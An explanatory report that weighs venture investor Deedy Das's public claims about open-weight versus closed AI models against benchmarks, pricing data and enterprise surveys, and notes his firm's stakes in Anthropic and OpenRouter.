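# Deedy Das on open-weight and closed AI models

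## Who is Deedy Das, and where does he state his views on open and closed models?

Deedy Das is a partner at Menlo Ventures, a Californian venture capital firm, and a widely read commentator on AI on the social network X. He regularly writes about the competition between open-weight models, which anyone can download, and closed models, which customers can only rent from the company that made them. He has discussed how close open-weight models have come to the best closed ones, and how this affects companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Menlo owns a large stake in Anthropic, whose models are closed. Das's own investments also include a company that sells access to both kinds of model.

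### Career

Das grew up between Calcutta and the San Francisco Bay Area and studied computer science at Cornell, according to *Deedy Das*, his profile on Menlo Ventures' website. He then spent five years in technical jobs at Facebook and Google. At Google, he helped Search interpret queries and built much of what users see when they look up a sports score.

After Google, he joined the founding team of Glean, a startup that sells search across a company's internal documents. He started as an engineer, became an engineering manager, and then created and ran Glean Assistant, an AI assistant for office work that is built on language models and brought in a significant part of the company's revenue. Glean grew from fewer than 10 employees to more than 300 while he was there. He later began investing in companies that make or sell language models.

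Menlo Ventures hired Das as a principal, a rank below partner, and announced it on 14 March 2024 in *Menlo Welcomes New AI Infrastructure Investor Deedy Das*. Tim Tully, the partner who wrote the announcement, recalled that he and Das had argued for weeks in Twitter messages about the future of vector databases. The firm made Das a partner on 15 September 2025. Its notice, *Celebrating Deedy Das’ Promotion to Partner*, credits him with winning investments and with an audience of more than 200,000 followers on X and 100,000 on LinkedIn.

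### Open-weight and closed models

A language model consists mostly of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training adjusts until the model produces useful text. The developer of an open-weight model publishes those numbers. For example, anyone with enough hardware can download Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, run it privately and modify it. Anthropic's model, Claude, is closed, which means Anthropic keeps the weights to itself. Customers use Claude through Anthropic's apps or through an API, which lets their software send requests to the hosted model. API customers usually pay per token, a piece of text about three quarters of an English word long.

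Customers of a closed model lose access when it goes offline, while anyone who has already downloaded an open model's weights still has the file. In 2026 the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, offline under an export-control order, according to Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026).

Das usually writes "open source" where this reference has "open-weight". *OpenRouter Now Processes More Than a Quadrillion Tokens a Year*, a May 2026 Menlo Ventures post by Das and his colleague Matt Murphy, calls Kimi K2, an earlier Moonshot model, a "popular open-source model". Many people in the industry use the phrase this way, but it comes from software, where it means that outsiders get the source code and the right to study, change and rebuild the program from it. Weights alone don't allow that, because rebuilding a model also takes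 the training data and training code, and developers who publish weights often keep both private. James Landay, who directs Stanford HAI, calls the release of weights without the rest "open distribution". For a model to count as open source, the institute wants the code, the tooling, and either the training data or an auditable account of it.

The difference between open weights and open source matters little for most of what Das writes, because his claims tend to be about how well a model performs and what it costs, and a user can check either with the weights alone. It would matter if someone took his term "open source" to mean that outsiders can see how Moonshot built Kimi, or could build it again.

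Open and closed developers also earn money differently. A closed developer charges for access to a model that nobody else can offer without its permission. It can therefore set a price well above the cost of running the model, as long as customers think the model is better. Anthropic, a closed developer, took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier, as Franzen (2026) reported from the company's stock market filing in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*.

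The developer of an open-weight model can sell hosted access, but so can any other firm that downloads the weights, if the licence allows it. In their 2026 post, Das and Murphy imagine a customer whose requests fall back from one host to another among "say, five providers serving a model". This competition pushes the price towards the cost of computing alone, so the developer has to recover the cost of training some other way.

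It is still unclear where "somewhere else" is. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, Yoav Artzi points out that open-source software relies on donated labour, whereas training a model also requires paying for hardware and energy. He adds that if open-weight developers train on the outputs of closed models (distillation), the closed labs are paying part of the costs. Some large companies have their own reasons to support open-weight models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz signed a public letter backing them in July 2026, and Axios' *Open-source AI push could create troubles for venture capital* (2026) suggests that the signatories see such models as a source of demand. Nvidia, for example, sells chips used to run them.

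### What Menlo and Das have invested in

Menlo first invested in Anthropic in 2023, before the company had a product or any revenue. It led the Series D funding round a year later and has invested in every round since, according to Menlo Ventures' *Menlo Turns 50 and Announces $3B in Fresh Capital* (2026). Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. A person familiar with the investment told Reuters that Menlo had by then invested over $1 billion for a stake of nearly 1.5%, worth more than $20 billion at that price (VCCircle, *Anthropic's $1.5 tn debut rewrites venture capital rules; Menlo, Spark win big*, 2026).

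Murphy led that investment a year before Das arrived. The portfolio on Das's profile consists of OpenRouter, Goodfire, OpenHands, Delphi and Wispr Flow, and does not include Anthropic. Partners in venture firms normally receive a share of the profits from the firm's funds, but Das's share of the Anthropic gain, if any, is not public.

Das's own connection to Anthropic is through the Anthology Fund, a $100 million pool for young AI companies that Menlo and Anthropic launched in July 2024. Accounts differ on who financed it. At the launch, Anthropic described the fund as "financed by Menlo", with Anthropic providing access to its products and research and $25,000 in free credits for each startup. Menlo calls Das's part in the launch "instrumental", and INSEAD's *Deedy Das*, a short biography from his time as a principal, describes him as co-leading the fund and working closely with Anthropic.

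The fund does not require its companies to use Claude, but Menlo Ventures' page for applicants, *Powering AI Innovation*, assumes that the best developers will want to. Das (2025) reported in *Q3 2025 Anthology Fund Update* that the fund had backed more than 45 companies by October 2025. By June 2026 it had backed more than 60. Some of these companies have a use for open weights. For example, Goodfire, where Das sits on the board, studies what happens inside AI models, which an outside company can do freely only if it can get the models' weights.

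OpenRouter is more relevant to this report. Its single API gives developers access to hundreds of models, including closed ones from Anthropic and Google and open-weight ones from Meta and Mistral, and they pay one bill for all of them. Menlo first backed it through the Anthology Fund and then led its $40 million Series A round, which Murphy and Das announced in Menlo Ventures' *Investing in OpenRouter, the One API for All AI* (2025). Das became an observer on its board. OpenRouter (2026) names Menlo among the existing investors in its next round, which valued the company at $1.3 billion. A few months later, the payments company Stripe agreed to buy it. Bloomberg's early account, in Fortune's *Stripe clinches over $7 billion deal to buy AI firm OpenRouter* (2026), put the price at over $7 billion, while Albergotti (2026), in *Stripe agrees to acquire OpenRouter for $8 billion*, put it at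 $8 billion.

These holdings give Menlo conflicting incentives. The Anthropic stake is worth more if companies keep paying a premium for closed models, which gives anyone at Menlo a reason to doubt that open-weight models are good enough to replace them. Axios treats the spread of open-weight models as a direct threat to OpenAI and Anthropic, and so to the venture firms that own parts of them. But OpenRouter does best when developers have many good models and hosts to choose from, which gives Menlo a reason to welcome each strong open-weight release. "You do not always want the very best models", Murphy and Das wrote when they announced the investment, which is reasonable advice for an engineer and also a sales pitch for OpenRouter. OpenRouter sells access to Claude as well, so the incentive isn't purely to favour open models.

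Menlo's share of Anthropic is worth more than twice what Stripe agreed to pay for all of OpenRouter, and Menlo owns only part of OpenRouter. But OpenRouter is Das's own deal, and a partner's reputation depends heavily on his own deals. Das also has an interest as a commentator with a large following, because a dramatic post on the day of a big release gains him readers, whether the release favours open or closed models.

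A skeptic could therefore find a financial motive for nearly any of Das's opinions. Praise for a Chinese open-weight model would benefit OpenRouter, and praise for Claude would benefit Menlo. That makes motive a poor guide to whether he is right, so it is more useful to compare his claims with measurements. The dates help a little, since in 2023 he worked at Glean and did not yet have a stake in Menlo's investments.

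### Where his views are on record

Das has published most of his views on open-weight models in short posts on X, where he writes as @deedydas. According to Slush's *Deedy Das*, a speaker biography for the 2026 Slush technology conference, his writing there has received more than 750 million views. His posts on open and closed models tend to appear on the day a developer releases a model, as his post on Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking did in November 2025. Such a post is good evidence of what he thought on that date, before he knew how things would turn out, but weaker evidence of a settled view. The test scores available on release day are often the developer's own, a short post leaves little room for qualifications, and an author who later changes his mind may never go back to say so.

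The two main long interviews from 2025 only partly fill that gap. Das appeared on TBPN, a technology talk show, on 2 July 2025. The readily available account is a third party's summary, TBPN Digest's *Deedy Das on the Anthology Fund, competing with AI labs* (2025), which has no passage on open-weight models. The closest it comes is his advice that founders who fear competition from the labs pick a market of about $50 million in revenue, too small for a company of Anthropic's size to bother with, and grow quickly. He also recalled that the Anthology Fund had backed at least one company with a different approach to building models, and that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had approved it without friction.

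The summary describes the fund as "backed by Anthropic", but Anthropic announced that Menlo was financing it. It also describes OpenRouter as closing a "large series B", but Menlo had announced a Series A the week before. The summary can therefore support the gist of what Das argued, but not his exact wording.

The second interview is an 85-minute episode of the Latent Space podcast, published on 14 November 2025 as *Anthropic, Glean & OpenRouter*. Latent Space provides a list of topics with timestamps but no transcript. The longest segment, at more than twenty-three minutes, is titled "Claude Artifacts and Product Innovation". The episode also covers OpenRouter for about twenty minutes, Anthropic's growth and market share for a little over two, and Prime Intellect, an Anthology company that works on distributed training, for about two. None of the listed topics is specifically about open-weight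 models, so whatever Das said about them came up in passing.

Menlo's market reports contain the most data but are the least personal source for Das's views. The firm surveys companies about which models they use and pay for, and its reports represent the firm's views unless Das is a named author. He is one of five people named on *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update*, published on 31 July 2025. Tully, Das and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 150 technical leaders at startups and large companies for it. It is fair to hold him to the report's conclusions, but not to attribute any particular sentence to him. One conclusion is that closed models ran 87% of companies' AI workloads, a figure that National Law Review's *Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI* repeated from Menlo's press release. Another is that Anthropic is the new market leader. Menlo invests in Anthropic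 and so had an interest in that result, though that alone doesn't make it wrong. Menlo's blog posts about OpenRouter also have shared authorship, but only between Das and Murphy.

Only a small part of Das's record from 2023 to 2025 can be found and dated. Nearly all the longer material comes from the second half of that period: the OpenRouter announcement in June 2025, the TBPN interview and the market report in July, and the Latent Space episode in November. For 2023 and 2024 there is little beyond scattered short posts, and no complete public archive of them. If no statement from Das turns up about an important release in those years, he may not have commented on it, or his post may now be hard to find.

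## Does he think open models are catching up with closed ones?

Das has twice said publicly that open models are catching up with closed ones. In early 2025 he described a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek as close to the best available, and in November 2025 he wrote that a Chinese open-source model was number one. The November model ranked first on several benchmarks but second on a leading measure that combines many benchmarks. Das made each remark in response to a release, and he did not estimate how large the gap was or when it might close.

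### From Llama 2 to Kimi K2

No remark by Das has turned up on Llama 2 or Mistral's first models in 2023, or on Meta's Llama 3 and 3.1 in 2024. His view of Llama 3.1 would be especially useful, because its largest version, which Meta released on 23 July 2024, was about as good as the closed models of the day. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmark results into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *Llama 3.1-405B* gives the model 128 points, level with OpenAI's GPT-4o from ten weeks earlier and two points below Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It ranked second among the 67 models Epoch then tracked. Open-weight models had nearly caught up once already, more than a year before Das announced a turning point.

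DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1, which works through a problem in writing before it answers, in January 2025. The company's chatbot soon reached the top of the American app stores. Das, then a principal at Menlo, called DeepSeek threatening because "they open-sourced a model that's near state of the art" and priced it low, Entrepreneur reported. He didn't name the model, though R1 was the one in the news. "Near" is a fairly modest claim, and some critics of other open-weight releases agreed with it. *Llama Does Not Look Good 4 Anything*, an April 2025 review on the forum LessWrong, put DeepSeek in the same class as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.

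The review's main subject was Llama 4, which Meta had just released to a very poor reception. One of the new models, Maverick, ranked second on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, but Meta had entered a different version from the one it let people download. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, pointed out that the Arena version was "optimized for conversationality", according to VentureBeat's *Meta defends Llama 4 release against reports of mixed quality, blames bugs*. In one user's test, Maverick solved only 16% of the 225 coding tasks in the aider polyglot benchmark, well below older models such as DeepSeek V3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Meta replied that hosting companies needed several days to set the models up properly, and denied training the models on test questions. Das is not among the critics VentureBeat quotes, and no post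 by him about Llama 4's coding has turned up.

He also made no known comment at the time on Kimi K2, which Moonshot released in July 2025, or on Alibaba's Qwen models. In the OpenRouter announcement a month earlier, he and Murphy argued only that developers don't always need the best model, which could be true even if open-weight models were far behind.

Kimi K2 was a good model with uneven abilities. The AI blogger thezvi, in *Kimi K2*, thought it might be the best model for creative writing, but not a frontier model overall. On Lech Mazur's own benchmarks, it came first at writing short stories but did badly on hallucinations (made-up facts). thezvi warned readers not to conclude that a lab or a country has "caught up" because its new model is the best at something on the day it comes out.

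### The Kimi K2 Thinking post

On 6 November 2025, Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking, a version of K2 that reasons in writing as R1 does. Das called it "a turning point in AI" and wrote, "A Chinese open-source model is #1." The quotation appears in *Chinese AI startup Moonshot outperforms GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5*, The Digital Insider's repost of an article Kaur (2025) wrote for AI News on 11 November. *Are DeepSeek Moments the New Normal?* (Thorbecke, 2025) also quotes an unnamed Menlo partner as saying "turning point in AI".

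The AI News article doesn't explain which ranking "#1" referred to. It was probably the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam, because Moonshot listed that score first in its announcement and much of the press coverage led with it. But K2 Thinking topped other rankings that week too. Moonshot reported that the model had the highest scores on two tests of web research, BrowseComp and Seal-0. The consultancy Artificial Analysis measured its score on a test of tool use at 93%, the highest the consultancy had measured for any model. K2 Thinking was also the most popular model among developers on Hugging Face, the main site for downloading open-weight models, according to The Star's *Why new model of China's Moonshot AI stirs 'DeepSeek moment' debate*.

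Humanity's Last Exam has about 2,500 difficult questions from many academic subjects. Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety created it because models were nearing full marks on older tests, which made the best ones hard to tell apart. Moonshot reported 44.9% for K2 Thinking and 41.7% for GPT-5. Praas and Sánchez (2025) noted in *Moonshot AI shows open source models keep improving* that these were the company's own figures, and described the two models as close.

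Moonshot also let the model use tools during the exam, according to United Nations University. That makes a large difference because a model that can search the web or run code doesn't have to rely on what it learned in training. *Kimi K2 Thinking*, a LessWrong review by the blogger who had covered K2, cites an outside score of 23.9%, which put the model in second place. Artificial Analysis ran the exam without tools and got 22.3%, behind GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4. If Das meant this exam, his claim was right only for the version with tools.

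BrowseComp tests how well a model browses the web and how persistently it searches for hard-to-find information. K2 Thinking scored 60.2%, compared with 54.9% for GPT-5 and 24.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking emerges as leading open source AI* in VentureBeat.

Some of Moonshot's results came from a "heavy" mode, in which the model makes up to eight attempts at a question in parallel and then combines them into one answer. All About Industries' *Kimi K2 Thinking* reported that, according to experts at Hugging Face, many of the record scores depended on this mode. If a model gets a question right on 40% of its attempts, eight independent attempts would include at least one right answer about 98% of the time. The real gain is much smaller, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes and still has to pick out any right answer it produces. Heavy mode also takes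 up to eight times as much computing.

A heavy-mode score for one model therefore can't be compared with an ordinary score for another. VentureBeat reported that GPT-5 matched K2 Thinking in some comparisons where GPT-5 also combined several attempts. Heavy mode probably also explains why 42neurons' *Kimi K2 Thinking's benchmark performance* gives K2 Thinking 51% on Humanity's Last Exam, while most accounts give 44.9%.

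### Leading one test and trailing overall

K2 Thinking did less well on software engineering. On SWE-bench Verified, which asks a model to fix real problems in existing programs, it scored below both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 by Moonshot's own figures, according to *Kimi K2 Thinking outperforms proprietary models with new techniques*. K2 Thinking came second, one point behind GPT-5, on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines ten tests.

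| Test | What it covers | Kimi K2 Thinking | GPT-5 | Who reported it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Hard academic questions | 44.9% | 41.7% | Moonshot |
| BrowseComp | Finding information on the web | 60.2% | 54.9% | Moonshot |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software | 71.3% | 74.9% | Moonshot |
| Intelligence Index | Ten tests combined | 67 | 68 | Artificial Analysis |

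A combined score dilutes any single strength. Suppose an index weights ten tests equally, and a model leads its rival by six points on one but trails by two points on each of the others. The lead adds 0.6 points to its average and the deficits take away 1.8, so it finishes 1.2 points behind overall. Its developer could still truthfully advertise a clear win on the test where it leads.

Which of two models ranks higher can depend on the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 36 points below K2 Thinking on BrowseComp but about six points above it on SWE-bench Verified. A company could reasonably choose K2 Thinking for research and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for programming.

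Developers can also choose which scores to publish and which to aim for in training. The LessWrong review argued that people who compare open and closed models usually pick the open model's best benchmark, and predicted that K2 Thinking would do worse on practical work than its scores implied. The model also used 140 million tokens of text on the Intelligence Index tests, more than any other model tested and nearly twice as many as GPT-5 Codex, OpenAI's coding model.

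Early users disagreed about how good Kimi K2 Thinking was. One, who posts as Prinz and doesn't use models for mathematics or coding, found it "obviously worse than GPT-5 Thinking, but by a relatively modest margin". Mazur reported that it got stuck in loops on many of his word puzzles and never answered them. Others found it comparable to GPT-5, or better at explaining type theory, a branch of logic used in programming languages. These are anecdotes, and the reviewer was struck by how few there were for a model with such high scores. Aigazine's *Kimi K2 Thinking emerges as a top open-source AI model* reported that it ranked seventh on a leaderboard for text models and second among the open ones.

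OpenAI released GPT-5.1 six days after K2 Thinking, according to IBM's *Open source models surpass closed models*. By 17 November, when Thorbecke's column appeared, GPT-5.1 was first on the Intelligence Index and K2 Thinking was still second.

Das's post was therefore accurate about some benchmarks but misleading if readers took it to mean that the world's best model was now open-weight. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, similarly called K2 Thinking another case of an open-source model passing a closed one, and VentureBeat's reporter wrote that the gap had "effectively collapsed" for high-end reasoning and coding. Lambert was more careful, saying he thought Chinese labs were catching up but that the best open models were still about four to six months behind the best closed ones in raw performance.

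Lambert's estimate fits the index better than K2 Thinking's second place in the world suggests. OpenAI released GPT-5, a closed model, in August 2025, and in November K2 Thinking was still a point below GPT-5's score. By that measure it was at least three months behind.

Das's two remarks go from "near state of the art" to "#1" in under a year. He may have become more convinced that open-weight models were catching up, but two remarks about different models are weak evidence of that. The phrase "turning point" suggests he expected the change to last, and later models offer a way to check whether it did.

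### The gap in 2026

Researchers can measure the gap in points or in months. The gap in points is the difference between the best closed and best open-weight scores on the same test on the same date. It shrinks when a test becomes too easy. For example, thezvi reported in *Kimi K2.5* that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scored 96% on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, while the leading closed model scored 100%. A closed model that already has full marks can't extend its lead on that test, however much it improves.

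Researchers measure the gap in months by counting the time between a closed model reaching a score and an open-weight model matching it. Matuschak (2024), in *LLaMa*, counted about 16 months between the release of GPT-4 in March 2023 and that of Llama 3.1, the first open-weight model to match it on three tests of general knowledge, school mathematics and short programming tasks. Yet on Epoch's index, Llama 3.1 had the same score as GPT-4o, released only ten weeks earlier. Both figures are correct because Llama 3.1 beat GPT-4, by 22 points on the programming test, and so caught up with an old closed model and a recent one on the same day. The gap therefore depends heavily on which closed model the count starts from, and it can drop suddenly when a strong open-weight model comes out.

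By early 2026, Artificial Analysis considered Kimi K2.5 "closer than ever to the frontier", behind only models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Moonshot announced the model's successor, Kimi K3, on 16 July 2026. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly three times as many as K2, and can take in a million tokens at once, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Moonshot published the weights later that month, as Latent Space (2026) reported.

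K3's reception was much like K2 Thinking's, on a larger scale. Arena, the company behind Chatbot Arena, also runs a web development ranking in which developers choose the better of two models' attempts at the same task. K3 debuted in first place, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and led six of the seven categories. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) said the American lead was "gone".

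Moonshot itself claimed less, writing in its launch post that K3 still trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall and was less pleasant to use, according to Dubach (2026), in *I Tried Kimi K3 Inside Claude Code*. This is the most convincing evidence that a gap remained, because a company has little reason to understate its own model's abilities on launch day. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* nonetheless judged that open models were closer to the state of the art than at any time since Llama 3 in 2024.

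thezvi put a number on the distance. In *On Kimi K3*, he estimated that K3 was at least four months behind the closed frontier, and probably six. This is one person's judgement, which he didn't calculate from a single index, but it is close to what Lambert had said about K2 Thinking eight months earlier. thezvi himself thought the gap had narrowed in months. He added that "the months are denser now": closed models were improving faster, so six months in 2026 covered more progress than six months used to. Open-weight models could therefore be catching up in time while falling further behind in ability.

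K3 was months behind closed models in July 2026, which suggests that open-weight models had not permanently caught up in November 2025. But they had kept pace with closed models that were improving quickly, which Llama 4 had failed to do the year before. That supports a weaker version of Das's claim, that the strongest Chinese open-weight models regularly compete with closed ones while staying a few months behind the frontier.

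Das may hold that weaker view himself, but there is no known record of him revising the November post or commenting on Kimi K3. His May 2026 post with Murphy about OpenRouter doesn't rank Kimi K2 against closed models.

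## What does he think open models do to the closed labs' business?

Das expects companies to keep paying extra for closed models where better results are worth the money, above all in programming. He has also said that cost worries him. He does not appear to have predicted how much revenue open-weight models will take from OpenAI or Anthropic. He discusses the economics most fully in the November 2025 Latent Space interview, in a section mostly about Anthropic. The machine-generated transcript identifies speakers only by number and garbles many names, so it is a better guide to his arguments than to his exact words. The speakers mention Kimi K2 but not the newer K2 Thinking, so they probably recorded the interview before Das called K2 Thinking a turning point.

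### How open weights push prices down

Competition between hosts pushes the price of an open-weight model towards the cost of computing, because hosts haven't paid for the training and customers can easily switch to another host running the same model. A closed lab has no rival hosts, but customers will pay it more than the open-weight price only if it offers better results, products or service.

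The differences in price are large. Gordon (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory*, listed what four developers charged for output tokens in July 2026:

| Model | Weights | Price per million output tokens | Cost of 100 million output tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | $50 | $5,000 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | $15 | $1,500 |
| GLM-5.2 (from the Chinese company Z.ai) | Open | $4.40 | $440 |
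| DeepSeek V4 | Open | $0.87 | $87 |

Fable costs a little over three times as much as K3, but K3 costs seventeen times as much as DeepSeek V4. thezvi therefore thought K3 was too expensive to use in place of the smaller open models and expected it to usually lose to the top closed ones.

By late July, competition between hosts had not yet lowered K3's price. The programmer Simon Willison noted that OpenRouter already offered the model from seven hosts, most of them at Moonshot's own price. This was very soon after the release, but Willison (2026) also described a licence term that could keep the price up. A company that sells access to models and takes in more than $20 million a year must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before it can use K3 commercially. K2 Thinking's looser licence only required the largest users to display the name "Kimi K2" in their products, according to Kaur.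 K3 is also expensive to host. According to Semafor, the Nvidia chips needed to run its most capable version cost several million dollars.

Open models' prices can also go up. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that DeepSeek raised its output prices by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6 on 16 August, and calls this the first increase in an open model's list price. From $0.87 per million tokens, the new price would be roughly $2 to $4, still less than a tenth of Fable's.

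Training costs affect these prices only indirectly, because a host's costs are the same however much Moonshot spent on training. Thorbecke wrote that Moonshot had developed K2 Thinking "at a fraction of the cost", and Kaur quoted an analyst, Zhang Yi, who saw a "cliff-like drop" in what Chinese companies spend on training. If training is cheap, more companies can afford to give a good model away, and a closed lab that spends billions on research has more competitors to stay ahead of.

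### Cost per token and cost per finished task

Customers want finished work, and a cheaper model may need more tokens or more attempts to produce it. Wing's *Kimi*, a venture firm's analysis, calls K3 a "token wastrel" for this reason.

Suppose Fable uses 100,000 output tokens on a programming task, which costs $5, and K3 uses twice as many, which costs $3. Suppose also that Fable succeeds on 90% of attempts and K3 on 60% (both rates are invented). Counting failed attempts, each finished task costs about $5.60 with Fable and $5 with K3, so K3 is still slightly cheaper. But if an engineer spends $20 worth of time on every failure, the cost rises to about $7.80 with Fable and $18.30 with K3. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) uses this argument to defend premium prices.

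The result depends on the task. If both models nearly always succeed, as they might when summarising a document, there are few failures to pay for, and K3's lower price makes it the better choice. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* puts K3's cost per task much lower than Fable 5's. The argument for paying more is therefore strongest for difficult work where mistakes are expensive.

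### Why Das expects customers to stay

Das bases his own argument more on customers' habits than on cost per task. He told Latent Space that models had perhaps become commodities "to an extent", since the best ones were about equally good at many things. But once customers are used to a model that fits their needs, he said, "they don't really churn off it". Hobbyists do leave, but large companies often buy computing capacity and dedicated instances of a model for long periods, which ties them to it.

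He also thinks programming differs from most uses of AI. He guessed that fewer than 10 million of ChatGPT's 800 million users ask questions that need a very smart model. The rest want help with a dishwasher or an email, and a better model wouldn't bring in more of them. But in coding "there's always an increasing frontier", so Anthropic can expect each improvement to bring in revenue. Das used the comparison to explain why OpenAI was hard to catch in consumer products, but it also implies that if ordinary users already have all the quality they need, a cheap open-weight model can serve them as well as an expensive closed one.

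One of the hosts said that Anthropic could charge a premium for Claude because it was better. Das agreed, but added, "I still do worry". He said that many people were concerned about cost, and that he was glad of Anthropic's position but didn't know when it might change. Comparing Anthropic with companies that sell heavily customised software, he described its strategy as "scale fast, keep it cheap, get everybody on it". "Cheap" here is relative to those companies, so it doesn't contradict the premium over other models.

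His broader theory, which he warned the hosts might be "an ill formed thought", is that the hardest part of a technology to build is the easiest to defend. Training a frontier model is harder than building an application on top of one, so he expected model companies to capture more of the value, "net of competition from other model providers". He thought Anthropic could enter an application company's market far more easily than an application company could enter Anthropic's. He had sounded more reassuring in July, when he told TBPN that the labs faced too much revenue pressure to chase small markets, according to TBPN Digest. By the autumn he thought Anthropic or OpenAI could take on most applications if they chose to.

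Open-weight models are a serious problem for this theory, because an application company can now download the hardest part to build. Gordon reported that Cursor, which makes a coding tool, used Kimi to help build its own coding agent, Composer 2. Cursor sells to programmers, the customers Das considers most willing to pay for quality. His caveat about competition from other model providers covers cases like this, but he didn't discuss how strong that competition might become.

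### What Menlo's surveys found

Menlo has published three surveys estimating the share of companies' model use that goes to open-weight models. Menlo owns part of Anthropic, which it named the market leader in both 2025 surveys.

| Survey dates | Respondents | What the share measures | Open-weight share | Is Das an author? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 24 September to 8 October 2024 | 600 US IT decision-makers at companies with 50 or more employees | Model usage | 19% | No |
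| 30 June to 10 July 2025 | 150 technical decision-makers at funded startups and at companies with 5,000 or more employees | Workloads in production, weighted by size | 13% | Yes |
| 7 to 25 November 2025 | 495 US decision-makers on AI at large companies | Estimated spending, based on production use | 11% | Yes |

The open-weight share fell only one point from 2023 in Menlo Ventures' *2024: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (2024), and the larger decline came in 2025. Menlo Ventures' mid-year update (2025) attributes it to open models performing nine to twelve months behind closed ones, the difficulty of running them, and companies' reluctance to use APIs from Chinese firms. One respondent had prototyped with Llama and DeepSeek but now ran everything on closed models. In December, Tully, Redfern and colleagues (2025), with Das as the third of four authors, blamed much of the decline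 on Meta, which had released no major new model since Llama 4. Chinese models accounted for just 1% of companies' API use.

The three figures aren't directly comparable, because Menlo changed both whom it asked and what it measured. The 2025 surveys also weighted answers by each customer's usage, so in a sample of 150 a few big users could have moved the result by several points. Das himself confused the measures when he told Latent Space that the mid-year shares were "spend numbers, not token numbers". A footnote in the update defines them as usage, not spending.

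The mid-year update also claims that companies switch models "for performance, not price". It cites the 66% of respondents who had upgraded within their existing provider, compared with only 11% who had changed provider, and the quick move to Claude 4 by Anthropic's customers. This shows that customers like new models, but not that they would ignore a much cheaper rival of similar quality. In the 2024 survey, companies that changed models cited price (44%) about as often as performance (42%). The December report makes a narrower prediction, that in 2026 users will pay more for performance in frontier uses such as coding, while the price of more and more non-frontier models approaches zero. This is close to what Das said in the interview.

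*Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, a survey by Menlo's rival a16z, put OpenAI in the lead, with about 56% of large companies' spending on models. In December, Menlo estimated that Anthropic led with 40%, compared with 27% for OpenAI. Both venture firms found Anthropic gaining, but the gap between their estimates is a good reason not to treat either firm's shares as precise.

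### What customers use when they can choose freely

Usage records avoid some of the problems with surveys. Vercel, a web hosting company, runs a gateway to many models, much as OpenRouter does. According to Wing, open-weight models carried 29% of the gateway's tokens in 2026 but received under 4% of the spending. Their share of tokens had almost tripled in two months. This implies that customers paid about a tenth as much for an open-weight token as for a closed one. People could therefore disagree about whether open-weight models matter, depending on whether they measure tokens or spending.

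Eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter by tokens in August 2026 had open weights, and Chinese companies had built seven of those eight, according to Mozilla. Das had already told Latent Space that many large companies use OpenRouter to test models, then settle on one and leave, which is a reason not to treat its rankings as market share. Free offers also distort the rankings. One of the hosts pointed out that xAI's Grok Code Fast was at the top because it was free.

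Das also takes OpenRouter as evidence that hosts of the same open model don't all offer an identical product. Speed, quality and context window (the amount of text the model can take in at once) can vary by host, and OpenRouter publishes these differences. This weakens the idea that hosts can compete only on price.

Das saw a risk for OpenRouter if prices fell faster than use grew. One of the hosts put OpenRouter's cut at about 5% of what customers spend. At July 2026 prices, it would earn $250 on 100 million output tokens from Fable and $4.35 on the same number from DeepSeek V4. OpenRouter needs open-weight models to attract developers, but it earns far more per token from expensive closed ones. Das's stake in the company therefore gives him less reason to hope for very cheap models than it might seem.

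Mozilla, which campaigns for open technology, also surveyed developers and found that 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones, with half using both. But open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. Only 17% of developers named poor performance as a challenge, fewer than named computing costs (27%) or security and compliance (26%). A year earlier, Menlo had listed the performance gap first. The two surveys asked different people, but Mozilla's result suggests that companies can hesitate over an open-weight model even when it is good enough.

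### Why developers give their weights away

Das does not appear to have explained why Meta or the Chinese labs publish their weights. The explanations on record come from other people.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution argues that publishing weights helps a company that has too few chips to serve all its customers. Krywko (2026) reported in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after it announced K3 because demand exceeded its computing capacity. Outside hosts can serve the customers Moonshot can't. This spreads the model, and Moonshot still sells its own API and subscriptions. Fortune's *Has the AI race shifted from U.S. vs. China to open* (2026) argues that American limits on chip exports forced Chinese companies to turn to cheap, open models. Chan thinks the limits only partly explain the shift.

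Nathan Lambert, who follows the Chinese labs closely, doubts that openness is their main aim. He writes in Interconnects' *Kimi K3* that most of them want to build the best intelligence possible, as OpenAI and Anthropic do. If he is right, they could stop publishing their best models once keeping them closed earns more. K3's tighter licence may be a small step in that direction.

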